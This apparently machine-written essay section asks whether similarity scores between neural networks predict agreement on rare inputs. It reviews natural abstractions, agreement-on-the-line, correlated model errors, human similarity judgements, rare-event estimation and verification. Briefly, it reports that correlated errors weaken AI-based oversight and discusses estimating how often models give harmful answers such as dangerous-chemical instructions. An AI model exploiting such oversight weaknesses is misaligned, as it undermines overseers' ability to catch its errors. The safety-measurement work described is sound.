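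In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader pointed out that claiming natural abstractions are unique is stronger than claiming they are useful. Different cultures and academic fields describe the same things with different concepts, which counts against uniqueness. Another reader thought the hypothesis was more plausible for "tree" than for "justice", because ideas about justice probably depend on human instincts and their particular evolutionary history.

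Wentworth replied that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but two people who do have one can't have versions that differ by an arbitrarily small amount. He argued that this is why people can learn a word from a few examples. It would also explain why nobody stopped thinking of trees as trees after first seeing wood cells under a microscope.

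If concepts are discrete in this way, that is the best reason to expect agreement on rare inputs. There would be few concepts close to "dog", so if a network matched people on every ordinary dog, "dog" might be the only concept that fit. But Wentworth allows for coarser and finer concepts. "Furry dog" is also a natural concept, and it fits a collection without hairless dogs just as well.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one system's concept must be translatable into another's. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same observations, which they divide into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent is a hidden variable in such a model, like the colour of a bicycle in a model of a picture's pixels. The theorem makes two assumptions:

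- Alice and Bob give the same probability to every possible observation.
- In each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known, so the latent accounts for everything they have in common.

Alice's latent is natural if, in addition, it can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. For example, two patches of a picture of a red bicycle would each reveal that the bicycle is red. Any latent Bob uses then determines Alice's, because it must contain all the information X₁ and X₂ share, including Alice's latent. The condition is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent.

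Like the linear identifiability theorem, this result lets us infer agreement on concepts from agreement on predictions, but it doesn't show that agreement on common inputs extends to rare ones. An approximate version exists, but it measures error as an average, in bits, so Bob's latent can omit hairless dogs altogether even when the permitted error is small.

The theorem also doesn't show that trained networks have natural latents. *Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of Wentworth's work, separates the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from the mathematical description of those abstractions. Only experiments can test that hypothesis.

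### What a high score is evidence of

On both accounts, a high score is evidence of a common cause, such as the structure of the world, and this cause extends agreement to rare inputs. The strength of the evidence depends on how often trained networks score high without having learned the same structure. By Bayes' rule,

odds of shared structure after a high score = odds before × P(high score | shared structure) / P(high score | no shared structure)

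Suppose half of all pairs of networks have learned the same structure, and 95% of those pairs agree about hairless dogs, compared with 20% of the rest. Then, before anyone computes a similarity score, a pair has a 57.5% chance of agreeing about hairless dogs.

If 90% of the pairs with shared structure score high and only 30% of the pairs without it do, a high score triples the odds of shared structure and raises the chance of agreement about hairless dogs to 76%. If 80% of the pairs without shared structure also score high, a high score barely changes the odds, and the chance of agreement rises only to 60%.

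A mathematical counterexample affects this argument only if training produces pairs of networks like it, so the question is how often trained networks match on common inputs and differ on rare ones. Ding and colleagues' results with BERT models suggest that the answer depends on the task. Distance between models on ordinary sentences predicted their differences on misleading sentence pairs moderately well, but predicted their differences in numerical reasoning hardly at all.

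How often the worst case occurs also depends on what is compared. Two networks with the same design and training data have more causes in common than a network and a person do, so a result for pairs of networks doesn't carry over to comparisons between a network's concept and the human label.

Even with strong evidence that two networks agree about a typical rare input, a search over many such inputs may well find a disagreement. If two networks have an independent 99% chance of agreeing about each of 1,000 rare concepts, they will disagree about ten on average, and the chance that they agree about all 1,000 is about one in 23,000. Nanda and colleagues' worst-case searches succeeded on trained networks, so training doesn't avoid the worst case for adversarially chosen inputs.

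### Agreement on shifted data

The best evidence for regular behaviour on new data comes from Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, who compared hundreds of image classifiers on more than 20 datasets that differed from the training data. For each pair of classifiers, they measured agreement, the share of images to which both give the same label. Let A be a pair's agreement on ordinary images and A′ its agreement on the shifted ones. On most datasets the pairs fell almost exactly on a line:

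Φ⁻¹(A′) = a × Φ⁻¹(A) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, a is 0.87 and b is −0.24. Two classifiers that agree on 95% of the ordinary photographs should agree on 88% of the foggy ones, and two that agree on 90% should agree on 81%.

The classifiers' accuracy followed a line with nearly the same slope and intercept as the line for agreement. A researcher can therefore estimate accuracy on shifted images without their correct labels, and where the lines held, the estimates were off by 2 percentage points or less on average. Other classifiers, such as random forests, often had a line for agreement too, but it didn't match their line for accuracy. The match seems to come from something about how neural networks learn.

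This result supports the view that trained networks avoid the worst case. Two networks that agree on clear photographs could, mathematically, disagree completely on foggy ones, but hundreds of trained networks didn't. However, the lines describe the networks' predictions rather than their similarity scores, and each point is an average over a whole dataset.

The pattern had exceptions from the start. Ordinary agreement explained only 23% of the variation in shifted agreement on images of cancer tissue from different hospitals (Camelyon17), and 42% on photographs from wildlife cameras (iWildCam). Accuracy didn't follow a clear line on these datasets either, so researchers can at least use agreement on unlabelled images as a warning that the pattern has failed.

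Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested the method more widely, with 1,444 models and 29 datasets. They used agreement to predict how the models would rank in accuracy on each dataset, then correlated the predicted ranking with the real one. These are some of the results:

| Test images | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| New photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial corruptions | 0.99 |
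| Objects photographed from unusual angles | 0.97 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.47 |
| Photographs selected because an earlier model misclassified them | 0.20 |
| Blond men, in a test of recognising blond hair | 0.16 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill | −0.53 |
| Cancer tissue from different hospitals | −0.64 |

The waterbirds, the blond men and the X-rays are each the subgroup that classifiers label least accurately in a larger dataset. Most of the blond people in the face training data are women, so classifiers learn to use sex as a clue and confidently label blond men as not blond. Several classifiers that rely on the same clue can agree about a blond man and all be wrong.

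The danger is a rare group that breaks a rule the network has learned to rely on, such as hairless dogs if the network recognises dogs by their fur. A group's small size doesn't cause the failure by itself. When Yu and colleagues tested the method on single categories of another dataset, without a misleading clue of this kind, the rank correlations were between 0.68 and 0.92.

Other researchers argue that standard tests make the lines look more general than they are. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the usual link between ordinary and shifted accuracy to datasets that leave out harmful changes in misleading clues. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used datasets for subsets where the link reverses. They found coherent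 subsets, sometimes more than half of a dataset, on which the models that were more accurate on ordinary images were less accurate.

Errors in the training labels can also reverse the link between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), networks learned to read digits whose colour was a misleading clue. The networks that were more accurate on ordinary digits were also more accurate on shifted digits when few labels were wrong, but less accurate on them when many were. The link stayed positive despite the wrong labels if training stopped before the networks had memorised them.

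### Agreeing and being wrong

Agreement between models on new data is evidence that they match the human label only if they don't all make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes a case of shared mistakes among fine-tuned copies of a single pretrained model. Copies that differed only in the order or selection of their fine-tuning data agreed on shifted data almost as often as on ordinary data, although their accuracy fell.

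When copies of CLIP were trained with different data orders, their high agreement on corrupted photographs made them look more accurate than they were. Accuracy estimates based on that agreement were off by 37% on average. Starting each copy's final layer from different random weights made the copies' errors more varied and reduced the figure to 15%.

Adversarial examples raise the same problem. An image altered to fool one classifier often fools others too, even ones with a different architecture. This suggests that the networks rely on some of the same features, since independent networks would be unlikely to share a weakness to a change that people can barely see.

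But the shared features are ones that people don't use. If two classifiers both call an adversarially altered image of a dog a lorry, they agree with each other but not with the human label. This is evidence that models converge, but against the idea that they converge on human concepts. Two classifiers fooled by the same image may also disagree, with one answering "lorry" and the other "fox". And some weaknesses are specific to one network, as with the metamers that other networks failed to recognise.

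Language models share mistakes as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Counting only joint errors keeps accurate models from looking alike just because they are usually right. Models agreed more often when they came from the same developer, shared a base architecture, or were more accurate. Some of this agreement may be harmless, since some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and better models may prefer them.

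*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

A recent example is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote didn't show which one.

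These results fit the view that training pushes models towards the same representation. They also mean that a model's similarity to other models is weak evidence about the human label, and that this evidence doesn't automatically get stronger as models improve.

### Human similarity judgements

A more direct test compares models with people. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset of 1.46 million judgements in which people saw pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. The choice is easy for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but harder for a knife, a table and a candelabra. People disagree so often that no model could match more than about 67% of their choices, while guessing would match 33%.

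For each set of three pictures, the researchers found the two with the most similar representations and counted the third as the model's odd one out. Across all the models, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of only 0.099 with the share of human choices matched. Making a network larger or changing its architecture had little effect on that share. The training objective and data mattered more, and models trained on captioned images, or on larger and more varied collections, matched people better. But among the models trained on captioned images, those with higher ImageNet accuracy matched people less well.

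The match also varied by concept. The models represented food and animals well but did worse on properties such as being related to sport or royalty. An average over all the judgements does not show this difference.

Later evidence about language models is more favourable. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe a study by Du and colleagues that used 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The researchers summarised each set of judgements in 66 dimensions. The models' dimensions closely matched people's, and many had obvious meanings, such as "animal-related". Both models are now several generations old, but two models are too few to show whether scale produced the match. The objects were also common ones with familiar names.

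Training on human judgements helps too. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a matrix W that changes the similarity between images i and j to

Sᵢⱼ = (W xᵢ) · (W xⱼ)

where xᵢ is the network's representation of image i. They chose W to make people's choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. The new similarities matched people substantially better on objects left out of the fit. They also did so on two datasets from other experiments, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones were close together.

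The improvement therefore extends to new objects, new participants and a new task. But the pictures in all three datasets show ordinary things, so they are only mildly unfamiliar. The results don't show that human judgements make a network more reliable on corrupted photographs, rare groups or adversarial images.

A linear map also can't separate two images that the network represents identically, such as a dog and an exact metamer of it. Training the whole network on human judgements could separate them, but only if the judgements, or the features learned from them, are relevant to how the two images differ.

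### Shared data and sparse data

Ramidi and Scharp accept that independently trained systems share a structure, but reject the conclusion that it reflects a fundamental level of reality. They argue that it could instead come from the learning algorithms, the way human brains process information, or the conditions on Earth, where people collect all the data. Cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see, and people choose what to photograph and write about. Huh and colleagues themselves add that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, and that the available hardware favours certain designs.

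One reply is that separately trained systems match surprisingly well. Ramidi and Scharp cite a study by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched a vision model's categories to a language model's without any paired examples. With ten categories, up to 100% of the matches were correct. A classifier built this way labelled 51.1% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. This shows that the two models share structure, but not where that structure comes from, because the photographs and the text both come from people describing the same surroundings.

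The cause of the convergence may not matter much to whether a model's concepts count as human. Training a network on pictures with English captions favors the distinctions English speakers make, whether or not those distinctions are fundamental. If human data cause the convergence, they may make a model's concepts more human on the kinds of input people often record, but we should expect less agreement on the kinds people seldom record.

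Modalities can also contain different information. Huh and colleagues' proof requires every image and every caption to identify an event completely, but a caption may not mention that a dog is hairless. They suggest that two models' representations can then match only as far as the information in their inputs overlaps. In their experiments, more detailed captions raised the similarity between image and text models, which is consistent with this suggestion.

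The pressure to solve many tasks is also weak for concepts that few examples depend on. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) supports the idea that varied tasks cause convergence, provided the tasks together span the underlying representation of the data. If no task depends on whether a dog is hairless, this pressure doesn't lead networks to represent hairlessness.

A preference for simplicity can even keep a network from learning a rare concept. Suppose a feature for hairless dogs would reduce a network's loss by 1 on each photograph of a hairless dog. If one photograph in a thousand shows such a dog, the feature lowers the average loss by 0.001. If the simplicity penalty for the feature is greater than that, the network will leave it out. Other networks trained in the same way will leave it out too, so they will converge while all missing a distinction that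 people make easily. Huh and colleagues accept that systems built for a special purpose may find shortcuts of this kind. A machine trained only to keep dogs off a road might be such a system.

Larger training collections contain more examples of rare things. The pattern that Bangachev and colleagues found for words suggests that errors shrink with the square root of the number of examples. If so, a model trained on a collection 100 times larger would represent a concept 100 times rarer equally well. Bangachev and colleagues also found signs that two models agree more when both have trained on more data.

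This moves the problem to rarer inputs without removing it. If a network needs 1,000 examples to learn a concept well, it needs ten million photographs to learn a concept that appears in one of every ten thousand, and a trillion to learn a concept that appears in one of every billion.

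## What measurements could bound disagreement on rare inputs?

Researchers who can't rely on training to produce agreement about rare concepts can try to measure that agreement. Several measurements bound or estimate disagreement on rare inputs better than a similarity score averaged over ordinary inputs. They differ in which inputs they cover, what they assume and how many resources they require.

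### Reporting the lowest scores

The easiest change is to report the lowest per-input scores alongside the mean. Kolling and colleagues found that the mean of their per-input score, PNKA, behaves much like CKA, so it can also hide the few images that two networks represent differently. They also compared word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, before and after attempts to remove social bias. The per-word scores showed that some methods had not changed the target words' embeddings as expected, which existing evaluations did not detect.

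The lowest score in a random sample limits how many inputs outside the sample can score lower. If the lowest of n scores is 0.7, then at 95% confidence no more than about 3/n of all inputs score below 0.7. For a sample of 10,000 inputs, that is 0.03%. The scores must be independent, so each new input should be compared with the same fixed reference collection. The average of the lowest 1% of scores is a lower bound on the average for any group that makes up at least 1% of the sample, including groups nobody has defined.

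These limits apply only to the score, which can be high even when the two systems reach different verdicts. In the earlier example with one rare neuron per system, PNKA was 0.97 for a typical hairless dog. A researcher can look for the worst concept as well as the worst input by computing the target on which the two systems' readouts align least.

### Sampling rare categories on purpose

To find out how often two systems disagree about hairless dogs, one can collect photographs of hairless dogs and count the disagreements. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent cases is

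(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 299, this is just under 5%. Zero disagreements in 299 cases therefore support, at 95% confidence, a disagreement rate below 1%. The required number of cases is roughly 3/p, and random sampling takes far more draws to collect them:

| Disagreement rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no disagreements | Random draws to collect them, if the category is one input in 10,000 |
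|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 590,000 |
| 1% | 299 | about 3 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 30 million |

Someone also has to find the hairless dogs among the three million photographs, which takes more than 4,000 hours at five seconds each. A classifier could do the sorting, but it might discard the hairless dogs it doesn't recognise as dogs, which are the cases that matter most.

Asking breeders for photographs is much easier, but the limit on disagreement would apply only to photographs like theirs, and studio portraits are weak evidence about dogs on a dark road. The cases must also be independent, and 299 frames from a video of one dog are closer to one case than to 299.

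A single disagreement raises the number of cases needed for the 1% limit from 299 to 473. Testing more categories also raises the number needed in each: 95% confidence that the 1% limit holds in all 100 of 100 categories requires 757 cases per category with no disagreements, or 75,700 in total.

Deliberate sampling works only for categories that someone has thought of. A random sample can put an upper bound on how common the others are. If a kind of input never appeared in n random draws, its probability is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 1,024 draws, the number of images in Huh and colleagues' comparison, the bound is about 0.3%. A service that processes a billion inputs could still receive almost three million of that kind.

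The kinds of input missing from a sample can also make up a large share of all inputs, even if each kind is rare. Suppose half of all inputs belong to 1,000 kinds that each make up 0.05%. A sample of 1,024 inputs will miss about 600 of these kinds, which together account for 30% of all inputs.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

If two systems disagree on one input in ten million, a random sample of a million will probably contain no disagreement, just as it would if the rate were one in a trillion. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating such small probabilities from few runs of a model. The researchers used small language models with one, two or four layers and fed them random tokens from eight sources, such as Python code and Spanish text. The rare event was that the model ranked a particular token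 first, and they chose tokens for which this happened with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution in which the event is more common, then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of input x and q(x) is its new probability, each occurrence of the event counts as

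p(x) / q(x)

Suppose hairless dogs make up one photograph in 10,000, and a researcher raises their share to one half while keeping the relative frequencies of different hairless dogs the same. Each hairless dog photograph then gets a weight of 0.0002 to correct for the oversampling. If two systems disagree on 30 of these photographs in 1,000 draws, and on nothing else, the estimated disagreement rate is 30 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or six in a million. Wu and Hilton chose the new distribution automatically, by calculating which tokens would make the rare event more likely.

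The other approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate an event's probability without finding an example of it. In Wu and Hilton's main version, the researcher records the model's activations on n inputs and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives n² artificial activations, so 65,536 inputs give more than four billion. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the event. It is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

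Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling fails if examples of the event are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, though the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

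In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested the methods on the same models. Importance sampling often estimated zero probability for the rarest tokens, and the extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Their own method repeatedly keeps the activations that come closest to producing the event and generates more like them. If one in ten activations passes each round, nine rounds reach an event with a probability of one in a billion.

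The new estimates were less biased but more scattered from token to token. When the researchers penalised underestimates heavily, the older extrapolation method did better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds, partly because the method may reach activations that no actual text produces. They also note that nobody has tested it on models of modern size.

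One could apply these methods to two models by defining the event as the models giving different verdicts. Importance sampling also requires the probability of each input, which nobody can calculate for street photographs. Wu and Hilton suggest drawing inputs from a generative model instead, but the estimate would then apply to the generated pictures.

Importance sampling already works on larger models for a related problem, estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from a copy of the model whose activations they had shifted to make harmful answers more common. After reweighting these answers, they matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10–20 times fewer samples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman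 and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general framework for generating rare outputs and estimating their probabilities.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. The estimated probability was five in a trillion for one question to the model Phi-4 and 1.5 in a thousand for a paraphrase of it. Testing one typical member of a category can therefore be a poor guide to the others.

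### Forecasting from near misses

A system may come close to failing on many inputs before it fails on one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to forecast the riskiest query in a large deployment from a much smaller test. For each test query, they measured the probability p that the model would show an unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They converted p to a score,

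ψ = −log(−log p)

and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b

Suppose that, on the line, one query in 100 scores above −1.5 and one in 1,000 scores above −1. The threshold rises by 0.5 with each further factor of ten, so one query in 100,000 should score above 0. These three scores correspond to p values of 1.1%, 6.6% and 37%. A test of 1,000 queries in which the model rarely misbehaved would therefore predict a serious risk among 100,000 queries.

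Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Across their tests of the riskiest such query, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time. The method could also forecast disagreement if there were a continuous measure of how close two models come to giving different verdicts. One candidate is the score that Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte maximised to create controversial digits.

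The forecast assumes that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, and that the line fitted to the highest test scores continues beyond the test. Jones and colleagues checked the forecast over at most three orders of magnitude. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be far too low when the test lacks a rare kind of input that deployment contains. For example, if the ten highest scores all come from furry dogs, the line is fitted only to furry dogs, and hairless dogs may score far above it.

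This also happened with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply to a toxic prompt with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They point out that no forecasting method can succeed if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models to make the forecast accurate, instead of changing the method. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error on new test sets by factors of 14 to 60. But the training needs examples of the rare kinds of input, and they tested the models only on kinds included in the training.

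### Proving agreement throughout a region

Equivalence verification replaces sampling with proof. Given two networks f₁ and f₂ and a region X of possible inputs, a program tries to prove that

‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε for every x in X

or, for classifiers, that both choose the same label for every x in X. A successful proof covers every input in the region, including rare, novel and adversarially chosen ones.

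The program works with ranges instead of individual inputs. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, f₁(x) is 2x and f₂(x) is 1.9x. Taken separately, the outputs range from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 1.9, which would allow a difference of 2. Tracking the difference gives 0.1x, which is never more than 0.1. Differential verification tracks the difference at every layer. The ranges become looser as they pass through the network, so if a proof fails, the program splits the region and tries each part.

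In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) compared neural networks with pruned copies, which had some of their connections removed. The networks controlled aircraft collision avoidance, recognised handwritten digits, or classified sprays of particles at CERN. All were small; the standard collision-avoidance network has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Their program proved that the outputs stayed close in 150 collision-avoidance problems and 352 digit problems, while the best general-purpose verifier proved this for 121 and 175, respectively.

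The problem is coNP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as networks grow. Tracking differences also helps less as the two networks' weights become less alike. Similarity scores are usually applied to networks trained from different random starting weights, which are therefore much harder to compare than a network and its pruned copy.

It is usually impossible to prove that two classifiers choose the same label throughout a large region, because pruning changes some labels. Teuber and colleagues instead require the copy to match the original only where the original's confidence is at least some level δ. Their program proved this for 77 of the particle-physics problems, compared with 18 for the general-purpose verifier. But for some networks the proof succeeded only with δ at 99.99999%, so the guarantee covers few inputs. It also requires the copy to repeat the original's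 confident errors, such as mislabeling a hairless dog.

A different relaxation allows some exceptions. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) certify that a compressed network stays within ε of the original on at least a chosen share of a region. They argue that a strict proof does not distinguish a copy that deviates on 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates on 10%. They tested the method on collision avoidance, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. However, the certificate measures the share by volume or by an assumed distribution of inputs, so a guarantee for 99.9% of a region could exclude every realistic photograph in it.

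All of these proofs need a mathematical description of the region. "Every image whose pixels differ from this photograph's by at most 1%" is easy to write down, but nobody has a formula for "every photograph of a hairless dog". A proof can therefore cover slight variations on one photograph of a hairless dog without covering photographs of other hairless dogs.

### When people have no clear verdict

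All these methods can compare two models, because a program can compute both verdicts. Comparing a model with the human label requires asking people, which becomes expensive. In their face experiment, Golan and colleagues tested three sets of 72 face pairs. Ninety participants each placed 72 pairs on a scale twice, for a total of 12,960 placements. The 75,700 cases for 100 rare categories would need 378,500 judgements if five people judged each case.

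Human mistakes also matter more as the target rate falls. If people mislabel 5% of hairless dogs, a perfect model will appear to disagree with them in about 15 of 299 cases. A majority vote of five people reduces the error rate to about 0.1% if their mistakes are independent. Voting doesn't help if people disagree because they use the word differently. In the face experiment, the other participants' average answer predicted each person's answers imperfectly, which limited how well any model could do.

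Using a model instead of people as the judge makes judgements easier to collect but changes what they measure. Wu and Hilton suggest defining "buggy code" as code in which GPT-4 reports a bug, and Angell and colleagues used language models to judge answers. The judge may make the same mistakes as the model under test. Even if its mistakes are independent, they can far outnumber real cases of a rare event. If the judge wrongly reports a disagreement on one input in 1,000, and the true probability of disagreement is one in a billion, the estimate will be about a million times too high.

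Some inputs have no human label. People may be unable to tell whether a blurred shape is a dog, or may never have decided whether "dog" covers a newly engineered animal. The disagreement rate is undefined on these inputs. Collecting more judgements can show that people are divided, but it can't establish a label when people have no answer.

One way to handle such inputs is to let people answer with probabilities, as in the experiment with controversial digits, and compare these with the model's. This measures whether the model is uncertain where people are, but doesn't settle which answer is right. Another way is to exclude the unclear cases and report how many there were. If people agree on only 280 of 299 photographs and the model matches all 280, the 95% limit on disagreement rises from 1% to about 1.1%. That limit applies only to hairless dogs that people can clearly identify, and the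 19 excluded photographs may be the strangest in the collection.
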